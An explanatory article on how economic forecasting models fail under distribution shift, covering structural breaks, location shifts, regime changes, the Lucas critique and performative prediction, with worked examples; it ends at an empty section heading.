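# Distribution Shift in Economic AI Models, and Agents That Detect Regime Change and Adapt

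## What does it mean for the economy to move outside a model's training data?

An economic forecasting model is a rule that uses known figures to estimate an unknown one, such as next quarter's inflation or the unemployment rate a year from now. Central banks, finance ministries and investment firms rely on these models, nearly all of which are built from past data. An analyst collects several decades of figures, chooses a general form for the rule, and has a computer find the version that best fits them. This method assumes that the economy will keep behaving as it did in those decades. Econometricians, who apply statistics to economics, call this assumption structural stability and have long distrusted it. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, trace the worry back to Jan Tinbergen in 1939.

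Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people now use it on.

### Inputs, outcomes and what can change

Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the outcome. In a model of inflation, x might hold the unemployment rate, the central bank's interest rate and last quarter's inflation, and y would be this quarter's inflation. Every past quarter supplies one pair (x, y). Statisticians treat the pairs as draws from a joint distribution P(x, y), which assigns a probability to each combination, and they split it into two factors:

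P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes which inputs the economy produces and how often. P(y | x) describes the outcomes that follow a given set of inputs, and it is what a forecaster wants to know. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) treats every forecasting method as a different way of estimating P(y | x), the distribution of the future given the past.

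In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a model was trained on US data from 2009 to 2021, when the Federal Reserve's policy rate never rose above 2.5%. By July 2023, the rate was above 5%. Even if households and firms responded to that rate exactly as they would have in 2015, the model would have to extrapolate, because its training data include no rate near 5%. Rates have fallen since, but the range of 3.50–3.75% given in the San Francisco Fed's *Labor Market in Balance but Inflation Elevated and Uncertain* (2026) would also lie outside that sample.

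A concept shift is a change in P(y | x): the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and slack in the economy (idle workers, idle capacity). In Liberty Street Economics' *Anatomy (not Autopsy) of the Phillips Curve* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, the economist Simone Lenzu describes the usual version, in which inflation π depends on expected inflation and on the gap between actual and normal activity:

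π(t) = β · expected π(t+1) + κ · gap(t)

The slope κ is the number of percentage points inflation rises when the gap widens by one point. If κ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a forecaster who still uses 0.5 will overestimate that rise tenfold. Inoue, Rossi and Wang (2024), in *Has the Phillips Curve Flattened?*, let the slope vary over time and found that it weakened from about 1980 and then recovered during the pandemic.

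The curve may have moved again. In 2023, Nicolas Petrosky-Nadeau, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, helped fit a version that related core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) to the number of unemployed workers per job vacancy. *When the curve moves, it's hard to stick the landing*, by the investment firm Marcellus, quotes at length from a 2026 note in which he compared that curve with newer data. At about one unemployed worker per vacancy, the 2023 curve implies inflation of roughly 2.5%, but the May 2026 figure was 3.4%. Petrosky-Nadeau takes the gap as a sign that the curve has shifted outward, and points to tariffs and energy disruptions as possible causes.

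Those causes expose a difficulty in the distinction, because no model's x holds everything that matters. Suppose a further variable z, say energy costs, also affects inflation. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x), summed over all values of z,

and a change in energy costs alone can alter the left-hand side while the full relation P(y | x, z) stays put. The same event is a concept shift for a model without energy costs and a covariate shift for a model that includes them. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) lists a related case, a change in some outside variable that drives both inputs and outcome, among the sources of a change in P(y | x).

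Lenzu makes this kind of argument about the Phillips curve. Using data on individual firms, Lenzu and three coauthors replaced the activity gap with real marginal cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of producing one more unit, and estimated a slope three to ten times as steep as the usual one. On this view, the curve only looked nearly flat because output was a poor stand-in for cost. The case study was Belgian manufacturing, though, and Lenzu adds that the slope itself can shift, since firms have recently been changing prices much more often. Better inputs would therefore remove some apparent concept shifts, but probably not all.

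Researchers usually consider a pure change in P(x) the least worrying kind, according to *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023), because a model learns P(y | x), which has not changed. This is somewhat reassuring when the sample includes at least a few cases near the new inputs, but it offers very little reassurance in the interest-rate example. Different kinds of change also occur together. Oancea (2026) argues in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* that the euro area's inflation surge changed the inputs, the response to them and the prevailing regime at the same time.

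### Breaks, drifts, outliers and regimes

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a shift by its start and end, with the distance between them as its width. A sudden break has a width of zero, as when the Swiss National Bank dropped its cap on the franc on a single morning in January 2015. Slow drift can be incremental, when one relation moves a little in each period, as when an ageing population lowers the share of adults who look for work. It can also be gradual in a narrower sense, when an old and a new relation coexist and a growing share of observations comes from the new one. Firms that switch one by one from yearly to monthly price reviews would produce that pattern.

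A strike or a hurricane can throw one month's output far off, after which the old relation resumes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count such one-off outliers as concept drift. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022) distinguishes change points from anomalies on the grounds that the data on both sides of a change point are normal, and each side is anomalous only relative to the other. The first odd observation looks the same in either case, and whether it counts as odd depends on the assumed noise distribution. If a quantity should be 100 and measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 105 or more should turn up less than once in three million measurements. Under a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which has fatter tails, Olteanu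 and colleagues put it at more than once in 2,500.

A regime is a period in which the economy follows roughly stable rules, and a regime change is the passage from one regime to another. Some regimes come back. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, illustrates this with a small model of US GDP growth:

y(t) = m(s) + ε(t)

Here s is 1 in an expansion and 2 in a recession, m(s) is average growth in that state, and ε(t) is random noise. Each quarter the economy stays in its state or leaves it with fixed probabilities. Hamilton uses the National Bureau of Economic Research's official recession dates to calculate average growth of 4.5% a year in expansions and a 95% chance that an expansion lasts into the next quarter, so a typical expansion lasts 20 quarters. Fitting the model to GDP alone, without the official dates, gives very similar numbers, which Hamilton cites against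 the view that a recession is only a run of bad shocks and has no rules of its own.

A regime never seen before is harder to handle. The probabilities of expansion and recession in this model must add up to one, so the formula will assign a pandemic lockdown to one or the other. Hamilton's framework allows for a permanent move to a new state, but an analyst has to add that state to the model, and there are no data to estimate its growth rate until it has occurred.

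### Two vocabularies

Economists and machine-learning researchers have separate names for much of this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams* (2024) pairs the "structural breaks" of econometrics with the "data shift" and "concept drift" of machine learning. The pairing is close but inexact. Boldea and Hall write a model with breaks as

y(t) = x(t)′θ(j) + u(t)

where u(t) is an error term and the parameters θ(j) hold for one stretch of time, j, and then jump to new values. Since θ governs how y depends on x, a structural break of this sort is a lasting concept shift with a date attached. A pure covariate shift leaves θ alone.

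Many economic models use past values of y as inputs, so a concept shift can also shift the input distribution, P(x). Consider y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + ε(t), whose long-run average is c/(1−φ). With c = 1 and φ = 0.5, the average is 2; if c rises to 2, the average becomes 4. Economists call this change in the average a location shift. It begins as a concept shift, because the same y(t−1) now leads to a higher y(t). One period later, the higher values start to enter the model as inputs, and P(x) shifts too.

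| Term | What changes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Anything in P(x, y) | Dataset shift, data shift |
| Covariate shift | P(x) only | Virtual drift, feature drift |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Real drift, conditional shift; concept drift when it happens over time |
| Structural break | Model parameters, lastingly, at some date | Change-point or break-point (for the date) |
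| Location shift | The average level of a series | Level shift, mean shift |
| Regime change | The set of rules the economy follows | Regime shift, regime switch |

Terminology varies widely. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for a change in P(y | x) alone. Olteanu and colleagues note that some writers reserve "shift" for abrupt changes and "drift" for smooth ones. Specialists in data streams use "concept drift" for both.

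### The models

An autoregression forecasts a variable from its own recent values. A vector autoregression does this for several variables together, so past interest rates can help forecast inflation. Penalised regression, of which the lasso is the best-known form, takes in many more inputs and penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero or close to it. A decision tree sorts past cases by yes-or-no questions (did unemployment rise last quarter?) and forecasts the average outcome of the group that matches the present case. Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient boosting, combine hundreds of trees. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of adjustable weights and can fit complicated curves. Chen and Wang describe the transformer, now the central type of neural network, as a vector autoregression whose fixed coefficients are replaced by weights that the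 network recomputes for each stretch of input.

Analysts usually train all of these on the series they want to forecast, or on closely related series. Developers instead pretrain a time-series foundation model once on a large collection of series from many fields, and it then forecasts a new series without refitting. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A user can give it recent figures and ask for a forecast, and its answer will also draw on whatever its training text, which ends at a cutoff date, contained about the economy. In an agent, a language model chooses steps, uses tools such as a database query or a regression, and acts on what they return. An adaptive agent also monitors its own results and changes its data, model or procedure in response.

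The effect of a shift on a forecasting method depends partly on how much of the past the method uses. *SynForecast* (2026) reports a controlled test on panels of 300 artificial monthly series, each with 144 observations. Each panel had two versions, one intact and one with a single jump in level of three times the typical standard deviation, and three methods forecast the last 18 months of both. A rule that repeats the value from a year earlier lost accuracy only when the jump fell within its last season. An exponential-smoothing model, which used the whole history, lost a little accuracy with any jump six or more months back. A neural network that used only the latest 18 observations was almost unaffected by earlier jumps but did badly when one fell inside its window.

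All these methods have little macroeconomic data to learn from. Sixty years of quarterly data contain only 240 observations. A vector autoregression with 100 series and four lags has 400 lag coefficients in each equation, too many for ordinary regression to estimate from so few observations. Regimes are scarcer still, and only eight US recessions began between 1966 and 2020. *SciML in the Wild* (2026) reports that purely data-driven models tend to overfit, or mistake accidents of the sample for rules, because the data are scarce, low-frequency and unstable. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, calls it a familiar scene when a researcher feeds a large panel of predictors into a random forest and an autoregression with four lags beats it soundly.

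### Forecasts, vintages and errors

A forecast estimates a figure for a future period, while a nowcast estimates one for the current or just-ended period before its official release. Nowcasts are useful because the first US GDP figure normally appears about a month after the quarter ends. Statistical offices then revise the figure as fuller records come in, sometimes for years. A data vintage is the set of figures as they stood on a given date.

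A backtest replays the past as if its outcomes were unknown, and a careful one gives the model, at each date, only the data vintage that existed then. Using today's revised figures instead is a form of leakage, because it gives the model information about the outcome before it makes its forecast. A live test compares forecasts with outcomes that did not yet exist when the forecasts were made. Hamilton's recession model has been tested both ways. In 2005, Marcelle Chauvet and Hamilton calculated its earlier recession probabilities using a separate historical vintage for each date. Since then, Hamilton's site has published a new probability every quarter and left it unrevised. The live record is more trustworthy, but it grows by only four observations a year.

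The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between outcomes y and forecasts ŷ:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (y(t) − ŷ(t))²

The square root of the mean squared error, the RMSE, is in the same units as the variable. Squaring gives large misses great weight. If a forecaster is off by half a point in 39 quarters and by 8 points in one, that one quarter accounts for 87% of the total squared error, so a few months of 2020 can determine which model scores best. Researchers often report error relative to a simple benchmark. Goulet Coulombe's hybrid of trees and linear terms had an RMSE 33% below an autoregression's for US unemployment one quarter ahead in 2007–2019. From 2021–22 on, the linear part of the same method worsened forecasts of several measures of real activity, because some of its inputs signalled a recession after the 2022 rate rises and none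 came. The mean absolute scaled error, which *SynForecast* uses, averages the absolute sizes of the misses and divides by the average miss of a naive rule, so errors can be compared across series in different units.

Some models give a range instead of a single number. The basic check for these models is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Very wide intervals pass this check easily, so Oancea also applies a score that penalises both width and misses. Averages can mislead here too. In Oancea's comparison on 48 economic and financial series, the method with the narrowest intervals fell short of its stated coverage on twenty.

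## Why does a fitted model go wrong when the economy changes?

A fitted model keeps the parameter values that suited its past data until someone refits it. If the economy changes in the meantime, the model's errors can grow for four reasons: the average level of the series has moved, the training data included too little of the new regime, the inputs now fall outside the range of that data, or a relation between variables has changed. Several of these usually happen at once, but they are worth separating because more data or a larger model helps with only some of them.

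### The mean moves

Suppose an analyst has fitted this autoregression to monthly inflation, in per cent:

y(t) = 0.4 + 0.8·y(t−1) + ε(t)

Its long-run mean is 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2, and the same equation can be written around that mean:

y(t) − 2 = 0.8·(y(t−1) − 2) + ε(t)

The one-month forecast therefore always closes a fifth of the gap between current inflation and 2, and the forecast for h months ahead is 2 + 0.8^h·(y − 2). If the true intercept rises from 0.4 to 1.2, the true mean rises to 6. Once inflation has settled at 6, the old model forecasts 5.2 for the next month, 3.05 for six months ahead and 2.27 for twelve months ahead. Inflation continues to average 6, so when the analyst runs the model again a month later, its forecasts are, on average, too low by the same amounts.

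Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call unanticipated location shifts "the key culprit" behind forecast failure, their term for large, systematic forecast errors. In one of their derivations, the error recurs even though the model is correct for the old regime and the forecaster knows its parameters exactly. In the example, inflation rises on average from 2 to 2.8, then 3.44, then 3.95, while the one-month forecasts for those three months are 2, 2.64 and 3.15. Each forecast is 0.8 too low because the model starts from the latest figure but still predicts a return towards 2.

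In a stable economy, leaving a relevant variable out of a model makes its forecast errors bigger, but they still average out to zero if the variable's average stays the same. Clements and Hendry sort the sources of forecast error by whether they move the average error away from zero. Noise in the estimated parameters mostly does not, and neither do many changes in slope. Shifts in the mean do, whether they happen after the forecast is made or went unnoticed in the training data.

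Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, point out that the mean also depends on persistence (0.8 in the example), so it can move without any change in the intercept. With the intercept still at 0.4, a rise in persistence from 0.8 to 0.933 takes the mean from 2 to 6. But if persistence drops to 0.5 while the intercept rises to 1, the mean stays at 2. The old model's forecasts are then too high when inflation is above 2 and too low when it is below, and the errors cancel.

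This weakness is widespread because most standard forecasting models pull their forecasts towards some long-run level. The review *Forecasting* (2020) lists among them vector autoregressions, dynamic factor models (which condense many series into a few common ones) and the general-equilibrium models that many central banks run. A rule with no such pull does better after a shift. In the example, repeating the latest figure gives average misses of 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on towards zero, because the latest figure already reflects the new mean. But this rule is as wrong as the autoregression in the first month, and in stable times its error variance is about 11% higher.

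When a model is refitted to a turbulent period, a close fit can be a sign that it will forecast poorly. Castle and colleagues fitted a first-order autoregression to monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020. It fitted the lockdown months very badly but forecast 2021 and the first half of 2022 well. When they added seven terms for particular months and stretches of 2020, the model fitted very closely but forecast very poorly. Their explanation is that an unmodelled jump in the sample pushes estimated persistence towards one, and a model with a persistence of one has no old mean to return to.

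### The sample is mostly calm

The second mechanism does not need a new regime. It can occur when the sample already contains the regime in question but not much of it. Pool 480 months in which inflation averaged 2 with 60 months in which it averaged 6, and the estimated mean is

(480·2 + 60·6)/540 = 2.44

When the high-inflation regime returns, a forecast of 2.44 is too low by 3.56 points. Adding another 480 calm months to the sample lowers the forecast to 2.24 and increases the miss to 3.76. The pooled mean is still the single number with the smallest squared error over the whole sample. The extra calm months also reduce the average squared error due to pooling from 1.58 to 0.89, so an analyst who looked only at that average would conclude that the model had improved.

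Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, blames this mechanism for most of the failure to forecast the 2021 surge in US inflation. The argument uses the same weighted average. Let T(N) months come from the normal regime, with intercept α(N), and T(C) from a regime of supply disruption, with a higher intercept α(C). The full-sample estimate is then

α̂ ≈ (T(N)/T)·α(N) + (T(C)/T)·α(C)

and it approaches α(N) as the share of disrupted months goes to zero. Forecasts made at the start of a disruption are too low at every horizon. The weighting is exact for a simple mean but only approximate for an autoregression, where the jump between regimes also inflates estimated persistence, as in the UK example. That would offset part of the bias once inflation was already high. It would not help while the latest figures were still low.

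### The inputs leave the training range

What a model forecasts for inputs it has never met depends almost entirely on its form. Take again the sample in which the policy rate never rose above 2.5%, and suppose a linear regression on it gives

inflation = 3 − 0.6·(policy rate)

At a rate of 2.5%, the model forecasts inflation of 1.5%. At 5.25% it forecasts −0.15%, which means falling prices, and the forecast keeps dropping without limit as the rate rises. A regression tree fitted to the same data might put all months with a rate above 2% in one final group, where inflation averaged 1.65%. The tree would then forecast 1.65% whether the rate is 2.1%, 5.25% or 15%, and it is partly luck which model's forecast is closer to actual inflation.

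The tree also cannot forecast a value above the highest outcome in its training data, because each forecast is an average of past outcomes. If inflation never passed 4% in the sample, the tree cannot forecast 6%, whatever the inputs. A random forest has the same limit because it averages many trees. Gradient boosting adds up trees that correct one another's errors, so its forecast can slightly exceed the old maximum, but it too stops changing once the inputs are far outside their old range. Analysts can loosen the limit by having the tree forecast the change in inflation and adding that to the latest level. The limit then applies to the size of the change. Far from the training data, some neural networks continue along straight lines and others flatten out, depending on the type of units they use.

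Penalised regression pulls forecasts towards the training mean. If the analyst measures all inputs from their averages and the penalty shrinks every slope to zero, only the intercept is left, which is the average outcome in the sample. Suppose this average is 2, the true slope on one input is 1, and the penalty halves it. When the input is half a point above its average, the forecast is 2.25 instead of 2.5, a small error to accept in exchange for steadier estimates. When the input is four points above its average, the forecast is 4 instead of 6. Analysts usually choose the strength of the penalty by testing on historical data, and if those data contain only small deviations, the larger error never appears in the tests.

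In *Predictive economics*, a review of machine learning in economics, Pereira (2025) says that machine learning models adapted faster than traditional methods during the COVID-19 shock, and attributes this to frequent retraining. Pereira also warns that accuracy can deteriorate under structural breaks, especially in models without economic guidance.

### A predictor starts to mislead

In the remaining case, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, though the inputs themselves may look ordinary. Suppose y = 2 + 0.5x + ε, where ε is noise and x has mean zero and variance 4. Using x lowers the mean squared error by 0.5²·4 = 1 compared with always forecasting 2. Now suppose the slope changes to −0.5. The fitted model's forecast is then off by x, on top of the noise. This adds 4 to the mean squared error. Always forecasting 2 would add only 1, so using x now makes the forecasts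 worse. Goulet Coulombe's false recession signals after the 2022 rate rises look like an example of this.

The errors in this example average zero because x does. If x averaged 3 instead, the old model's forecasts would be 3 points too high on average, and the change in slope would also be a location shift. Clements and Hendry note that changes in slope that don't change the mean are hard to detect and may do little visible harm to forecasts, even while they seriously mislead a policymaker who relies on the slope.

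*Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) describes forecast failure as what happens when a forecaster does not recognise that a variable's predictive power has changed. It adds that forecasts can also get worse when the variance of the outcome rises, even if no coefficient has changed. A run of bad forecasts therefore does not prove that the relation between predictor and outcome has changed. One cause of real changes in that relation is that people behave differently when policy changes, which is the basis of the Lucas critique.

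### A general limit on the error

Learning theory offers a result that puts these problems into one inequality, for a simpler task. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a recession will begin within a year. An analyst learns a rule h from source data S (here, the old regime) and uses it on target data T (the new one). Write ε(S, h) and ε(T, h) for the share of cases the rule gets wrong in each. Then, for every rule h in the class H from which the analyst chooses,

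ε(T, h) ≤ ε(S, h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the error in the old regime, which the analyst can measure and reduce.

The divergence d compares the inputs of the two regimes by how often pairs of rules in H disagree on them. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and the largest difference between these fractions across all pairs is ½·d. If every pair disagrees about equally often in both regimes, the change in inputs does not matter to rules of this kind. Estimating d requires no outcomes, so an analyst can do it as soon as new inputs come in, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new. Ben-David and colleagues used a linear classifier as a shortcut, but it gives a lower limit on d, and a safe bound would need an upper limit.

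The last term is the error of the best joint rule:

λ = the smallest value of ε(S, h) + ε(T, h) over all rules in H

The proof compares h with h\*, the rule with the lowest combined error on the source and target, λ. On the target, h's error is at most h\*'s error plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree. That rate is at most ½·d higher on the target than on the source, where it is at most the sum of the two rules' errors. Since h\*'s source and target errors add up to λ, h's target error is at most its source error plus ½·d plus λ. If the source error is 10%, ½·d is 0.15 and λ is 0.05, the target error is at most 30%. It may be much lower, because the bound is often loose.

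Inputs outside the old range raise d, while changed relations between inputs and outcomes raise λ. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on adapting pretrained robot models, says that λ "absorbs concept shift". If the inputs stay the same but every outcome is reversed, so that the signs that used to precede a recession now precede an expansion, then d is zero and a monitor that checks only the inputs detects no change. But any rule that was wrong in a share e of old cases is wrong in 1 − e of the new ones, so λ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

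To estimate λ, the analyst needs the error of h\* in the new regime, which requires outcomes from that regime. Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough of these outcomes, there would be no need to adapt an old rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of two target problems that match on everything in the source data and differ only in a region the source does not cover. No learner can guarantee a low error on both from the source data alone. Ben-David and colleagues could ignore λ in their own experiments, which applied a classifier trained on reviews of one type of product to reviews of another, because reviewers use much the same words to praise or criticize any product. Economists have no comparable reason to ignore λ when they apply an old Phillips curve to a new regime.

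### When nobody knows which regime comes next

The bound takes the new regime as given, and forecasters rarely have that luxury. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, extends it to an economy that switches at random between calm and crisis. Let π be the share of crisis periods in the training data, p the probability that a calm period gives way to a crisis in the next one, and R(0) and R(1) a rule's error rates in calm and crisis. For a forecast made in a calm period,

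future error − training error = (p − π)·(R(1) − R(0))

This identity is exact, and it also holds if p is the share of crisis periods that actually follows. A rule that is wrong in 10% of calm periods and 40% of crisis periods has an error of 11.5% on data with 5% crises, but 25% in a stretch that is half crisis. The error rises because the later stretch has more crises than the sample did. The gap can also be negative. When regimes tend to last, a forecast made in a calm month has a p below the π of a long sample with many crises, so it is safer than the training record suggests.

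The worst case is a sample with no crisis data. Poudel constructs two economies with identical calm periods but opposite outcomes for inputs that occur only in a crisis. The two cannot be distinguished from calm data, so in at least one of them any learning method has an expected error at least p·½·d above the best achievable. With p at 5% and ½·d at 0.5, that is 2.5 percentage points, however many calm observations there are. Once the sample includes some crisis data, the worst-case excess error shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. The effective sample size grows slowly because neighbouring days in a long regime repeat much of the same information. If calm spells last 100 trading days on average and crises 25, Poudel's formula reduces 2,000 days, about eight years, to ten roughly independent blocks.

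Poudel also tested the theory on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, using five types of model to predict whether the next day's price would rise or fall. Each model was trained on eight years of data and tested on the next two. A penalty calculated with the true future share of crisis days had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the gap in error. When the penalty was calculated from the training data alone, the correlation was 0.084, indistinguishable from zero. Poudel concludes that regimes are easy to see in hindsight and that the main obstacle is predicting their arrival.

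Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The gap and the first penalty both contain the difference between the future and past shares of crisis days, so much of the 0.729 comes from that shared factor. The second penalty uses the probability of entering a crisis the next day, which is a poor guide to the share of crisis days over two years. The experiment shows that this simple estimate fails, but a better one might help somewhat more.

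### What more data or a larger model can cure

More data from the old regime fixes none of these four problems. It makes the estimates of the old mean and slopes more precise, and in a pooled sample it reduces the rare regime's share. Data from the new regime do help, but slowly if the analyst simply pools them with the old data. Adding 12 months at 6 to 480 months at 2 moves the pooled mean from 2.00 to 2.10.

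Ben-David and colleagues derive a threshold of roughly k/A² new observations, beyond which it is better to drop the old data, however much of it there is. Here k measures how complex the class of rules is (for a linear rule, the number of inputs plus one), and A combines the divergence with λ. In their illustration k is 1,601 and A is 0.715, which gives about 3,130 observations, or 260 years of data at one a month. A linear rule with four inputs and the same A would need only about ten. The formula leaves out constants, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a small model can clearly start afresh much sooner than a large one. As *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* points out, new data in this scheme reduce the weight of the divergence but not the divergence itself.

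A larger model can fix the problem of the mostly calm sample if some input reveals the current regime. It can then learn a mean of 2 for one regime and 6 for the other, instead of a single pooled mean between them. In Poudel's simulations, the penalty tracked the gap less closely for random forests than for logistic regression, possibly because the forests had partly learned the difference between regimes. The extra capacity doesn't help if no input reflects the current regime by the time of the forecast.

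Making a model larger does little to help it extrapolate. A deeper tree still averages old outcomes, and a linear model with more inputs still extends a fitted line for each one. Data from a wider range of conditions would help, such as data from earlier decades or from countries that have had policy rates of 5% or 10%, but only if inflation responds to rates in those data as it does in the economy being forecast. Otherwise, the model has less need to extrapolate but fits a relation that doesn't hold in that economy.

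Even the correct model with known parameters fails after a location shift, so adding capacity or old data cannot fix the problem. Changed relations are slightly easier to handle, because an apparent change may come from a missing variable that a larger model could include, such as energy costs in the Phillips curve. If the relation itself has changed, the analyst has to wait for outcomes from the new regime, which official statistics report monthly or quarterly.

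## What happens when people react to policies or to the forecasts themselves?

The relations in an economic model describe how households and firms behave. A new policy can give them reasons to behave differently, and so can a forecast if enough people act on it. In both cases, using the model helps cause the shift that makes it fail.

### The Lucas critique

The best-known version of this argument concerns policy. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, imagined sellers who see the price of their own good but can't tell at once whether demand for it has risen or all prices are rising. When prices rise faster than sellers expected, they partly mistake this for higher demand and produce more. An illustrative version with unemployment u, inflation π and expected inflation πᵉ, all in per cent, is

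u = 5 − 0.5·(π − πᵉ)

Suppose the central bank has kept inflation at about 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. Unemployment (u) and inflation (π), both in percent, then follow u = 6 − 0.5π. An analyst who fits a line to the data will find a stable trade-off in which 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%. If the central bank tries this, unemployment falls at first. But once people expect 6%, the relation becomes u = 8 − 0.5π, and unemployment is back at 5% with inflation still at 6%.

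The slope can also change. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If the two variances are equal, sellers attribute half of any surprise in their own price to their own market. If erratic policy triples σ², they attribute only a quarter of the surprise to their own market, and the slope halves.

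The errors can be large. Hall and Jorgenson estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms believed it was permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to invest while it lasts. By Lucas's rough calculation, a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one has about 4.5 times the effect their method implies.

Forecasters routinely adjusted the models of the time to correct for recent errors, and Lucas praised the resulting short-term forecasts. But he argued that a good forecasting record under the old policy is no evidence about what a new policy would do.

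### Do "deep" parameters stay fixed?

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how behaviour depends on the policy rule. An early attempt, *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, kept two existing US models but simulated them with people whose expectations adjust to the policy. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) recounts how economists later moved from large statistical models to smaller structural ones, which represent beliefs and reactions explicitly. A structural model's parameters, such as how patient households are and how easily firms can replace workers with machines, are supposed to be "deep", meaning that policy doesn't alter them. In the unemployment example, a structural modeller who knows the 5 and the 0.5, and knows that expectations follow policy, correctly predicts unemployment of 5% at 6% inflation.

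This only works if the deep parameters are constant, and they may not be. Lucas conceded in a footnote that technological change shifts production functions, probably in a way that resembles a random walk. Many structural models fix the share of firms that change their prices in a given quarter. But if higher inflation caused the more frequent price changes that Lenzu noted, that share depends on monetary policy.

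There is a logical problem too. Grossman writes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's own strategy is open to the Lucas critique. One way to explain this is that the strategy compares policy rules as if the public took each one to be permanent. But people who have lived through several rule changes will expect another, and this affects how they behave under the current rule.

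Structural models are therefore better suited than a fitted trade-off to the policy changes their builders had in mind, but they offer no general protection against concept shift. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* suggests that an AI system might instead learn people's reactions from the many past policy changes. That seems plausible for policies that resemble earlier ones, but for a new kind of policy the system would be extrapolating like any other model.

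### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, connects Lucas's point to prediction in general: acting on a model can disrupt the very facts from which its builders derived it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this into a theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters. Instead of one fixed distribution of data, there is a distribution D(θ) for each model, made up of the inputs and outcomes that arise when people act on that model's predictions. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it helps to create:

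PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with each case z = (x, y) drawn from D(θ)

Suppose a bank lends to a group of similar applicants and forecasts a single default rate θ for all of them. The higher the forecast, the more interest it charges, and the larger payments push some borrowers into default. The actual default rate, in per cent, is

4 + 0.5·θ

Before the bank charged for risk, 4% of borrowers defaulted. The bank uses this data to forecast a 4% default rate and raises its interest rates to match, and 6% of borrowers default. It retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 6%, but 7% default. The default rate rises to 7.5% and 7.75% in the next two rounds and converges to 8%, where the forecast matches the outcome.

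At 8% the model is performatively stable, which means that no other model fits the data it creates better, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly the loss function's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. For squared error in the lending example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable forecast halves in each round. If each extra point of forecast risk instead added 1.2 points of actual defaults, the default rate would go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and keep rising.

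Retraining can also make forecasts cycle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. A government could produce this pattern by rescuing every bank that a model gives at least a 50% chance of failing, if rescued banks always survived and all others failed. A model retrained on the rescued banks would forecast no failures, so the government would stop its rescues and the banks would fail. Retraining on those failures would make the model forecast failures again.

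A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. Each loan is scored 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. At the stable forecast of 8%, the mean squared error is 0.0736. If the bank always forecast zero, 4% of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.04. That forecast is biased, but it leads to fewer defaults, and repayment is easier to predict when nearly everyone repays. The bank's accuracy at 8% also hides that its own interest rates cause half the defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth.

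Perdomo and colleagues also simulated credit scoring with data on 18,357 borrowers. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer, but this didn't change whether they defaulted. It therefore changed P(y | x) as well as P(x), because a given number of credit lines now indicated a riskier applicant than before. Repeated retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter, but didn't converge when they were easy to alter.

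The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. In a real economy, interest rates and employment change between rounds of retraining, and loans may take years to default. A bank that sees defaults rise after it deploys a model can't easily tell how much of the rise the model caused.

### Stock-return predictors after publication

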